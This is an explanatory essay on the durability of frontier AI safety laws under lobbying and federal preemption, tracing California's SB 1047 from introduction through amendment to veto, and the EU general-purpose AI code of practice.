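# How binding AI safety rules hold up under lobbying and preemption

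## What a safety floor is and how one can be undone

A safety floor is a binding minimum set of safety duties that every covered AI developer must meet. It mostly covers the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which laws often define by training compute above 10^26 operations. A floor may require a developer to publish a safety framework (a document describing how the company assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them), report serious incidents to a government, or admit an outside auditor. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties.

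Companies, legislators and federal officials have fought over such rules since 2023, and the fights have continued after bills became law. A rule's durability is how well its content and enforcement withstand efforts to weaken, delay or cancel it over time. Much of that durability depends on the legislative process, American constitutional law and the behaviour of organised interests, which also affect rules in other fields.

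### Why anyone wants a floor

Making a model safe takes money and time. Testing requires staff and computing power, a bad result may delay a release, and a company may have to give up some profitable products. This extra cost or delay is usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to LessWrong's *alignment tax*, Christiano thought people could deal with the tax either by doing research to reduce it or by getting companies and governments to accept it.

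Competition weakens that willingness. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one cuts its safety testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once all have cut, they stand roughly where they would have stood anyway, but their systems are riskier. Drug companies also want to reach the market early. The paper argues that they don't race in the same way because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. A safety floor would do this for AI by imposing the same alignment tax on every rival, so that none would lose ground by being careful.

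In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that over 100 staff were moving to safety work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No law made Anthropic's competitors wait as well. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had argued that companies could do the same work without sacrificing commercial advantage if they slowed down together. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's frontier AI bill, it similarly wrote that without a law, developers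 could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but acknowledge that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the front-runner's spending and mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the race as a possibility to establish case by case, and adds that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices because job candidates prefer them. But he also calls the race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence on the long-term effectiveness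 of voluntary measures. There is a reason for a floor even without a race, because many harms from AI would fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, which leaves the company too little reason to prevent them.

A floor in the wrong place can make things worse. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, with the two sharing the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue is r times the product's final safety level β₁. The developer pays c₀β₀² to reach a starting level β₀, and the specialist pays c₁(β₁ − β₀)² to go further. Take r = 4, set both cost factors to 1, and split the revenue evenly:

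- With no rule, the developer stops at 1 and the specialist brings the product to 2. Each makes a profit of 3.
- With a floor of 1.8 on the specialist alone, the developer can invest nothing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 regardless. The developer's profit rises to 3.6 and the product ends up *less* safe than before, at 1.8.
- With a floor of 1.2 on the developer, final safety rises to 2.2. The developer's profit slips to 2.96 and the specialist's rises to 3.4, so a slightly different split would leave both ahead.

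The full model adds performance as a second attribute and lets the two sides bargain over the split, and the backfiring persists across a wide range of settings. Well-placed floors on both players do best, because each can then count on the other's investment. The model is stylised and treats safety as a single number that customers pay for, so it gives little indication of how large these effects would be. It does show why the choice of which companies a floor covers matters as much as its strictness.

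Another way to remove the race would be to replace competing developers with a consolidated project, a single national or international organisation that builds frontier AI. It would have no rival within its borders to fall behind, but its safety rules would be internal, and its leaders or the governments behind it could rewrite them.

### Where a rule can lose its force

A public rule can be weakened as early as the drafting stage. A sponsor can raise the compute threshold so that the rule covers fewer developers, or drop pre-harm enforcement, the power to penalise or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has occurred. A drafter can also create a duty without attaching a consequence for breaching it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) found this gap in a federal draft that would have had auditors judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate.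 It was not clear what would happen if the auditors judged them inadequate.

While a bill is moving through the legislature, legislators can give up provisions in exchange for votes, or leave the bill in committee until the session ends. A governor or president can then veto it or ask for changes as a condition of signing. Once it is law, an agency issues guidance on what the statute leaves open, but it can do so late, in little detail or not at all. Sometimes the agency has no power to fill those gaps. California's frontier AI law requires companies to publish safety frameworks, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with a minimal document written in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more.

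Enforcement needs staff, money and an official willing to bring a case, and a court can halt it. Amendments can come years later, when few people are watching. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Brown University political scientist Eric Patashnik gave the example of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. The law survived a ten-year campaign against it but lost its individual mandate and several of the cost controls that its economists had thought most important. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can undo a state rule at any point after enactment, even if the state leaves the text unchanged.

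These routes lead to different results, which news coverage often fails to distinguish. A narrowed rule is still law, but with fewer duties, fewer covered companies or smaller penalties. When a rule is lost through veto, repeal or preemption, no binding part of it remains. A rule can also remain fully in law while nobody applies it. Colorado's AI law, which dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, went from unenforced to narrowed within weeks in 2026. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that xAI sued, the US Department of Justice joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement. The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one. Jung describes the original statute as effectively killed, which is fair, but Colorado still has an AI law, so a count of laws in force would not show the change.

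### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state one. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes the forms preemption takes. In express preemption, Congress writes a clause into a statute that identifies the state laws it displaces. In field preemption, courts infer without such a clause that Congress left no room for state law, either because federal regulation is so pervasive or because the federal interest is so dominant. The Supreme Court has treated nuclear safety as such a field. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional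 powers over health and safety, but the Supreme Court has invoked this presumption inconsistently, so states cannot rely on it much.

The wording of an express clause can determine whether dozens of state laws survive. "Relating to" covers any state law with a connection to the subject. "Expressly regulates", the phrase Congress used in its anti-spam law, covers only state laws that name and regulate the subject on their face. States can't always avoid a clause by drafting a law differently. Federal law bars them from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, so California banned the sale of certain pork instead. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because, in a phrase Bullock quotes, it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Congress can protect some state laws with a savings clause, which lists the kinds of law that the statute leaves alone. The effect of a savings clause also depends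 greatly on its specific words, according to a short guide from Duke University (2022).

The direction of preemption matters more for durability than its legal category. The federal minimum wage is an example of floor preemption, because no state can authorise covered employers to pay less than the federal rate, but any state may require more. If Congress forbade states to go above that rate, it would be ceiling preemption. Buzbee (2009) notes that federal floors are common in regulation and ceilings far less so. *Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee 2007) argues that the two differ fundamentally in their institutional effects and are not mirror images. A state can make up for a weak national rule under a federal floor but not under a ceiling, so a federal mistake under a ceiling affects every state. The terms can mislead because one statute can set both a federal safety floor for developers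 and a ceiling on what states may require. A moratorium, such as the one Congress considered in 2025, bars state rules for a fixed period and need not put any federal duty in their place.

The case for a ceiling is serious. Its supporters, Adkins and colleagues write, cite the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise concentrated in federal agencies. Without preemption, national businesses face overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules. This argument is stronger for frontier models. A company trains one model and sells it everywhere, so the strictest large state may end up setting policy for people who never voted there. Opponents answer that states experiment, are closer to their voters, and catch harms that a federal agency did not foresee.

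Either way, the decision belongs mainly to Congress. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that the President generally cannot displace state law by issuing one. A federal regulation can preempt state law, as Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, but an agency can issue one only under authority from Congress. An executive order can still put pressure on states by telling the Justice Department to sue them or telling agencies to look for grants to withhold.

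### Why small groups tend to win, and when they don't

The standard account of who wins these contests starts with Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Imagine a rule that costs five companies $50 million each and gives 300 million people a benefit worth $2 each. The public gains $600 million and the companies lose $250 million, so the rule is worth having. But few people will write a letter or hire a lobbyist to gain $2, and each can hope that someone else will. George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), applied similar reasoning to government agencies and concluded that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit.

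If this account is right, AI developers will try to weaken a floor that costs them money. Stigler's version also implies that large developers may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order on AI made that accusation, blaming state laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", but Bullock notes that the signed version left it out. California's frontier law exempts startups and smaller companies, which weakens the accusation in that case.

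Safety rules are also at a disadvantage because their main benefit is a disaster that doesn't happen, which nobody can point to. Patashnik makes the same point about public health regulations, which may do a great deal of good but still struggle to build a broad coalition.

But the small group can lose when voters care about an issue and understand it, because politicians then have a reason to defy the lobbyists. The Affordable Care Act's ban on charging more for pre-existing conditions was popular from the day the law passed and has lasted, while the unpopular individual mandate did not. In AI policy, child safety has had similar protection. Bullock observes that Republican-led attempts to preempt state AI laws have typically included some concession on child safety because voters in both parties care about it. Industry can also split. Anthropic endorsed California's frontier bill in 2025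 while the trade groups CTA and Chamber for Progress lobbied against it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Legislators have more freedom to choose when they hear from well-funded companies on both sides. Public attention probably protects a law's headline provisions better than its definitions and thresholds, because the companies' lawyers will follow an argument about what counts as an adequate audit and few voters will.

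### How long statutes last

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* examines why some reforms last and others are undone after enactment. It covers reforms that lawmakers passed for the general public without the backing of powerful groups, and often against them, which is close to the position of an AI safety floor. According to Kelman's summary in *How to sustain reforms* (2008), reforms last best when they change institutions or the way government makes policy. Patashnik adds that durable laws create groups with a stake in keeping them, lead businesses to make investments they can't easily reverse, and divide the opposition. An AI law might gain defenders this way if it supports a profession of licensed auditors, but few people have a reason to fight for one that requires only a published document.

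Programmes are most at risk in their early years. Patashnik cites work by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that a federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being altered or ended in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes are changed or ended within a decade. Termination alone is rarer, at about 1 percent a year, and about 15 percent of programmes have ended after twenty years. Programmes that get through the first decade are much more likely to continue unaltered. Many federal programmes pay out money, so these figures apply only loosely to state rules that impose costs on a few rich companies, and if anything they seem to understate the risk to such rules. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, so most of its first decade is still ahead.

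Laws passed with support from both parties seem less likely to be repealed but more likely to be amended. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who wrote *Congress in Reverse*, found that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that one party passed alone than laws both parties supported. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) found that laws written by diverse coalitions are more likely to be amended than those written by strong, unified ones, though amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A plausible explanation is that a united majority writes a law that needs little adjustment, but its opponents will try to repeal it when they return to power, while a compromise needs more adjustment but is safer from repeal. A sponsor who compromises to win votes from the other party may therefore lower the risk of repeal but raise the risk that later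 amendments will weaken the law.

A rule can last without being good, though. Merrill (2018) points out in *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* that some of the most important American statutes, including the main antitrust law, have become extremely hard to amend, and that political polarisation is making this worse. If an AI statute were as hard to amend, Congress could not easily fix a badly placed floor of the kind Laufer and colleagues describe. Bullock considers the 2026 federal draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he opposed passing it as written, partly because its broad preemption might lock in rules that suit the models of 2026 but are too weak for later ones.

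## How California's SB 1047 was amended, passed and vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. It would have set the first binding minimum safety standards for frontier models in the United States. Wiener narrowed the bill several times, mostly to answer complaints from AI companies and investors. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The successive drafts and many of the letters about them are public, so readers can trace much of the text to the people who asked for it.

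### The bill as Wiener introduced it

The original text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. It had no cost test, although people usually remember the bill as covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. A company that found a cheaper way to build an equally capable model would still have had to comply.

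What a developer had to do depended on its own assessment. Before training, it had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. That meant the ability to help someone cause, for example, mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where this would be much harder without such a model. A developer that could rule this out certified so under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the other duties. A developer that couldn't had to:

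- protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy in its possession
- write and follow a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm
- follow guidance from a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, as well as federal guidance and industry best practice
- certify its compliance every year
- hold off training or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained

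All covered developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not punish employees who reported violations to the state's Attorney General. Outside audits were optional. Cloud companies had to check the identity and purpose of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. Both developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices.

Even if no harm had occurred, the Attorney General could ask a court for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A court could also order a developer to stop or to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

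### Narrowing in the spring

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI* (2024). In early June Wiener added the cost test, so a covered model had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. He also deleted the clause on models with similar performance. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics expected the clause to catch smaller developers over time. Supporters of regulation complained that the change weakened the bill's intent and longevity.

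The bill's ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk disappeared at about the same time, a large loss that got little attention. The ban was still there in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). By 18 June, it applied only to use and release, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

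The Assembly committee also made the bill stricter. It removed the self-assessment that had let developers exempt themselves from most duties, and added a requirement that, from 2028, developers get a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. Later drafts replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, so a negative audit alone would no longer have blocked a release.

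### Anthropic's requests and the August amendments

Anthropic's position in July was "support if amended". In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, but that the state was in no position to dictate precautions. Anthropic's own safety framework was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product launch. It argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what worked. Anthropic wanted the state to make companies publish protocols of their own design and be honest about them. Under its proposal, a company whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability.

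Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, listed them in an overview, and the final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Set against Anthropic's letter, it looks like this:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing protocols, false statements about them and imminent catastrophic risk | Civil penalties only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Mostly met |
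| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging "reasonable care" | Added, as relevant but not conclusive | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency takes over its main powers | Partly met |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped | Met |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Kept | Not met |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed | Met |
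| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Adopted, with full copies for the Attorney General on request | Met |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a compute threshold | Partly met |
| Expect less exact and reproducible tests | Test details due before release instead of before training, but still detailed enough to replicate | Partly met |
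| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | No mention of either | Partly met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Also covers reports of unreasonable risk at a company that is obeying the law | Not met |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Kept in, with lighter duties | Mostly not met |
| Remove the catch-all from the list of critical harms | Kept | Not met |
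| Allow 15 days for incident reports | 72 hours | Not met |

Anthropic (2024) reached a matching verdict when it wrote to Newsom on 21 August, placing the amended bill about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed.

The limit on civil penalties was the change that most clearly weakened the bill. In one respect it arguably went further than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have kept enforcement against a company that published no protocol, but under the final text such a company faced only a court order, with no civil penalty unless its failure led to harm or an imminent threat. The penalty for a first violation was capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, or $10 million for a $100 million model, while the bill's critical harms started at $500 million. Courts could add damages, but the threat of paying afterward is a weak deterrent against the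 worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

Even after this change, any bodily harm, property damage or imminent threat to public safety was enough for a penalty, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation. Some reporting overstated the change, including Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*, which described the Attorney General as no longer able to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The February version had allowed injunctions only where there was harm or an imminent threat, a condition the final text dropped. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, noted that general California law still reserves injunctions for wrongs that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar would have stayed high. Anthropic still worried about this power and called it a "vector for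 overreach".

Cutting the Frontier Model Division from the bill also weakened it, though less than the headlines suggested. The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would have set the compute thresholds, issued guidance and written the rules for auditors, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But the bill lost a specialist office that could charge fees to cover its own costs. An agency with many other jobs that relies on the general budget is easier to underfund.

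The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to judge, but it probably weakened the bill modestly while making the standard clearer. Reasonable assurance requires a developer to have good grounds to believe that its model will not cause a catastrophe, while reasonable care requires it to take the precautions a reasonable person would take. Courts know the second standard well because California law already makes people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. However, courts might have judged developers by industry habit, since one of the bill's factors was whether a company's protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. If every developer were careless, an average protocol would have looked adequate.

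Two changes mattered less. Removing the perjury provision weakened the bill little, because a senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement and existing law covers false filings with public agencies. The $10 million threshold meant that anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) had no duties as a developer. Encode Justice, another sponsor, put the cost of 10^26 operations at $100 million or more. At that price, the existing fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations comes to at least $30 million, so the new minimum would have changed nothing at first. It would have mattered only once the price of computing fell to about a third, and no agency could lower the minimum.

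Other amendments made the bill stronger. Earlier drafts required developers to send their protocols and audit reports to the Division, but the amended bill would have made them publish these documents, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Guidance for auditors became binding rules, and an auditor could face a penalty for knowingly misrepresenting something in a report. Audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Those drafts also contain a change that Calvin's list omits. The earlier text barred developers from using a dangerous model "commercially or publicly", while the final text barred any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It would therefore have covered a company that kept a model to itself and used it to write its own software.

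The August bill was therefore weaker on punishment and stronger on disclosure. That would have been a poor trade if companies ignored embarrassing reports, and the bill left developers free to ignore an auditor's recommendations. But published audits would have given journalists, courts and later legislatures evidence that nobody outside the companies had in 2024.

### What the opponents argued

The most serious objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download and modify. A developer can't recall published weights, yet SB 1047 required it to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor modified copies would pose unreasonable risks. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out in its *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August on behalf of a business coalition, that a stranger could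 fine-tune a model on weapons data that its developer had never used. Researchers quoted by CalChamber (2024) warned that the bill could discourage open releases and damage the research that depends on them.

Wiener had dealt with part of this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and holding developers responsible only where their model had materially helped to cause the harm. But if a model could help someone build a weapon, and cheap fine-tuning could strip out its safeguards, the bill would probably still have forbidden its open release. Opponents saw that as a heavy burden to impose over a hypothetical danger, while supporters would say that preventing such a release was the bill's purpose. The drafting was also untidy. The final definition of a "covered model derivative" seems to leave out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which are the copies most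 people would make.

The Chamber argued against the bill's approach to liability by comparing a model to an engine, saying no one would make an engine manufacturer guarantee that nobody could ever build a dangerous car around its product. Anthropic had answered a similar point in July. It said a laptop maker has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its machine to plan an attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and so has some duty to try. That argument seems right but limited. The Chamber also overstated the bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee and made no one automatically liable. The Chamber's better point was that nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a kind of disaster that had never happened, so a cautious company might hold back useful models until it found out.

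Anthropic's argument about premature standards was the strongest one against the original bill. If nobody yet knows which precautions work, a regulator may lock the industry into bad ones. The argument was weaker against the bill that reached Newsom, because companies would have written their own protocols and the state's guidance on them was not binding. By 21 August, Anthropic's remaining concern about standards was that binding rules for auditors might indirectly bring back prescriptive ones.

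OpenAI's letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, was headed "OPPOSE" and said the company favoured federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that only a "clear federal framework" would keep America ahead of rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise any of the bill's provisions. A supporter of the bill, in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, wanted to ask OpenAI whether it would back an identical federal law. That is a fair test, because the case for national rules concerns who should regulate and gives no reason to think the bill's duties were bad. Anthropic agreed that such rules might in theory be best made at the federal level, but doubted that Congress would act in time. The bill would not have applied where federal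 law preempted it.

### The campaign and the votes

Ghaffary (2024) reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on the bill. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with Y Combinator warning that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* lists well-known researchers among the opponents, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Stanford professors Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. All three had jobs or companies in the industry, though that does not make their objections insincere.

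Opposition from prominent California Democrats may have mattered more to a Democratic governor. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she rarely gave the state legislature her views on its bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Representative Ro Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, issued a statement against it. The Chamber quoted Pelosi in its alert, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it wrote to Newsom.

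The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice supported the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed it. So did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply with it. Anthropic did not quite endorse the bill, but told Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, while adding that it was not certain.

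The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, while the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 48–16. Assembly members can change their votes after the roll call, which may explain the difference. The Senate approved the amended text 30–9 the next day.

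Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine while the bill got weaker overall. The concessions may have prevented a worse result, but they didn't win over the opponents. The Assembly total fell short of the 54 votes, two-thirds of the chamber, needed to override a veto, and the legislature never overrode this one.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom (2024) wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He added that any rule had to rest on empirical evidence and keep pace with the technology.

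Newsom's criticism of the cost threshold had merit, because the dollar test would have become a worse guide to danger every year. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million when the law takes effect. If the price of computing then halves, a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without exceeding $100 million, so a new model as large as last year's covered ones is exempt. The bill would also have raised the dollar figure with inflation. The Government Operations Agency could have revised the compute threshold annually from 2027, but it could not have extended the law to a $20 million model, however dangerous.

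The February text also covered cheaper models of similar ability, but Wiener removed them in June because industry objected. Newsom then vetoed the bill partly because it left those models out.

Covering smaller models again would not have satisfied those critics. The 130 founders feared a law that reached start-ups, and a lower threshold would have reached more of them. The business lobby had no settled view on what should replace size. In the spring, a coalition of industry associations complained that the bill introduced "novel concepts", including the assessment of hazardous capabilities. In August, the Chamber complained that the bill relied on computing power and cost instead of capability. The bill's opponents might not have accepted any definition.

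Compute thresholds also have an advantage that Newsom did not discuss, which is that a developer can estimate before training how much computing power it will use. It can measure what the model can do only afterwards, so a law with duties that begin before training needs some test of this kind. The best design was probably a compute threshold and a capability clause, roughly what Wiener had introduced.

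Even so, an incomplete rule is not obviously worse than none. It creates false security only if people think it is complete. The veto also left the large models uncovered. SB 1047 avoided the misplaced floor that Laufer and colleagues warn about, because its duties fell mainly on the original developer.

The argument about deployment is weaker for this bill than for others because SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million. A general-purpose model used mostly to draft emails can also help with a cyberattack if someone asks it to, so its ordinary uses are a poor guide to its worst ones. Newsom had other laws for harms that do depend on the setting, and he noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days.

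Newsom's appeal to evidence is harder to dismiss. In 2024 nobody had good data on which precautions prevented catastrophes, and federal testing guidance was still in draft. But Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years, and Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. If both are right, a state has to legislate before the evidence is complete. The final bill's yearly revisions and company-written protocols were a reasonable way to do that.

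### How much did lobbying matter?

Industry pressure shaped the bill's text. Anthropic asked for specific changes in July and got many of them in August. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* quotes Wiener as having accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments", though not everything Anthropic wanted. The June cost test also followed complaints from industry.

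The evidence that industry influence led to the veto is circumstantial. Teri Olle, who directed one of the sponsoring groups, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry" in a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Some facts fit her account. Newsom's argument about size closely resembles the Chamber's claim, five weeks earlier, that the bill was too narrow because it ignored cheaper models. If Newsom had wanted a better-designed threshold, he could have asked for one in July, and Wiener said in the same release that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

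Other facts fit less well with the idea that lobbying led to the veto. Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He did not mention open models or developer liability, two of the opponents' main complaints. He had warned against overregulating AI in May, before the August letters, although companies may already have been talking to his office. His veto message may also omit reasons that mattered to him, since governors seldom cite pressure from donors or colleagues.

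No one can separate the companies' influence on Newsom's decision from that of Pelosi, Lofgren and the academics, who made similar arguments and may have believed them independently. Lobbying totals would not settle the question, because they don't show what Newsom would have done if the companies had spent nothing.

The vote counts suggest that pressure may work better on a governor than on a legislature. Olson's theory favours the companies, yet they lost by roughly three to one in both chambers and got the outcome they wanted only from Newsom's veto. Persuading one governor is much easier than persuading a majority of 120 legislators. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener built around transparency, as reported in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. His signature is equally consistent with having objected to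 SB 1047 on its merits and with having waited for a bill the industry could accept.

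## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2026

In August 2025 the European Union put binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, which California had failed to do a year earlier. The AI Act states these duties in four short points, and thirteen independent experts worked out the detail in a separate code of practice. Companies, campaigners and governments argued over every draft. Because the drafts are public and the experts often explained their changes, it is easier to see how outside pressure affected the text than it is with SB 1047.

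### The dispute of late 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate how AI is used. The proposal set strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but none specific to general-purpose models. ChatGPT changed the debate, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the companies that build such models.

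In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules on the models themselves. They argued that the risk lay in how people applied a model, so the law should govern uses, and developers should follow codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They also worried that strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with richer American companies.

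Newsom made a similar point about use when he vetoed SB 1047. But a business that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't inspect or retrain that model, so a law that regulates only uses puts the duty on the company with less power to make the product safe. Laufer and colleagues warn about misplacing the minimum safety standard in this way.

Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and adopt a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. Extra safety duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The three governments failed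 to keep general-purpose models out of the law, but they got part of what they wanted because a code became the main way to comply.

### Why the contest moved into drafting

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the models secure. It leaves open how many tests are enough, who should run them and how much risk is acceptable, and the code deals with those questions. A developer can sign the code or show compliance with the Act in some other way.

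In early 2025, Laura Caroli wrote in *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the real fight was over the code. She called it "a terrible mistake" to think, as many people outside Europe did, that the matter was closed once the Act had passed.

Leaving the detail to a code made it easier to weaken, but also easier to strengthen. Opponents can weaken Article 55 itself only if the Commission proposes an amendment and Parliament and most member states pass it. To weaken the code, they only had to persuade thirteen experts and the Commission officials who would approve the result, with no vote in Parliament. But the drafters could also add requirements that might never have passed a legislature, and the companies' main complaint was that they had done so.

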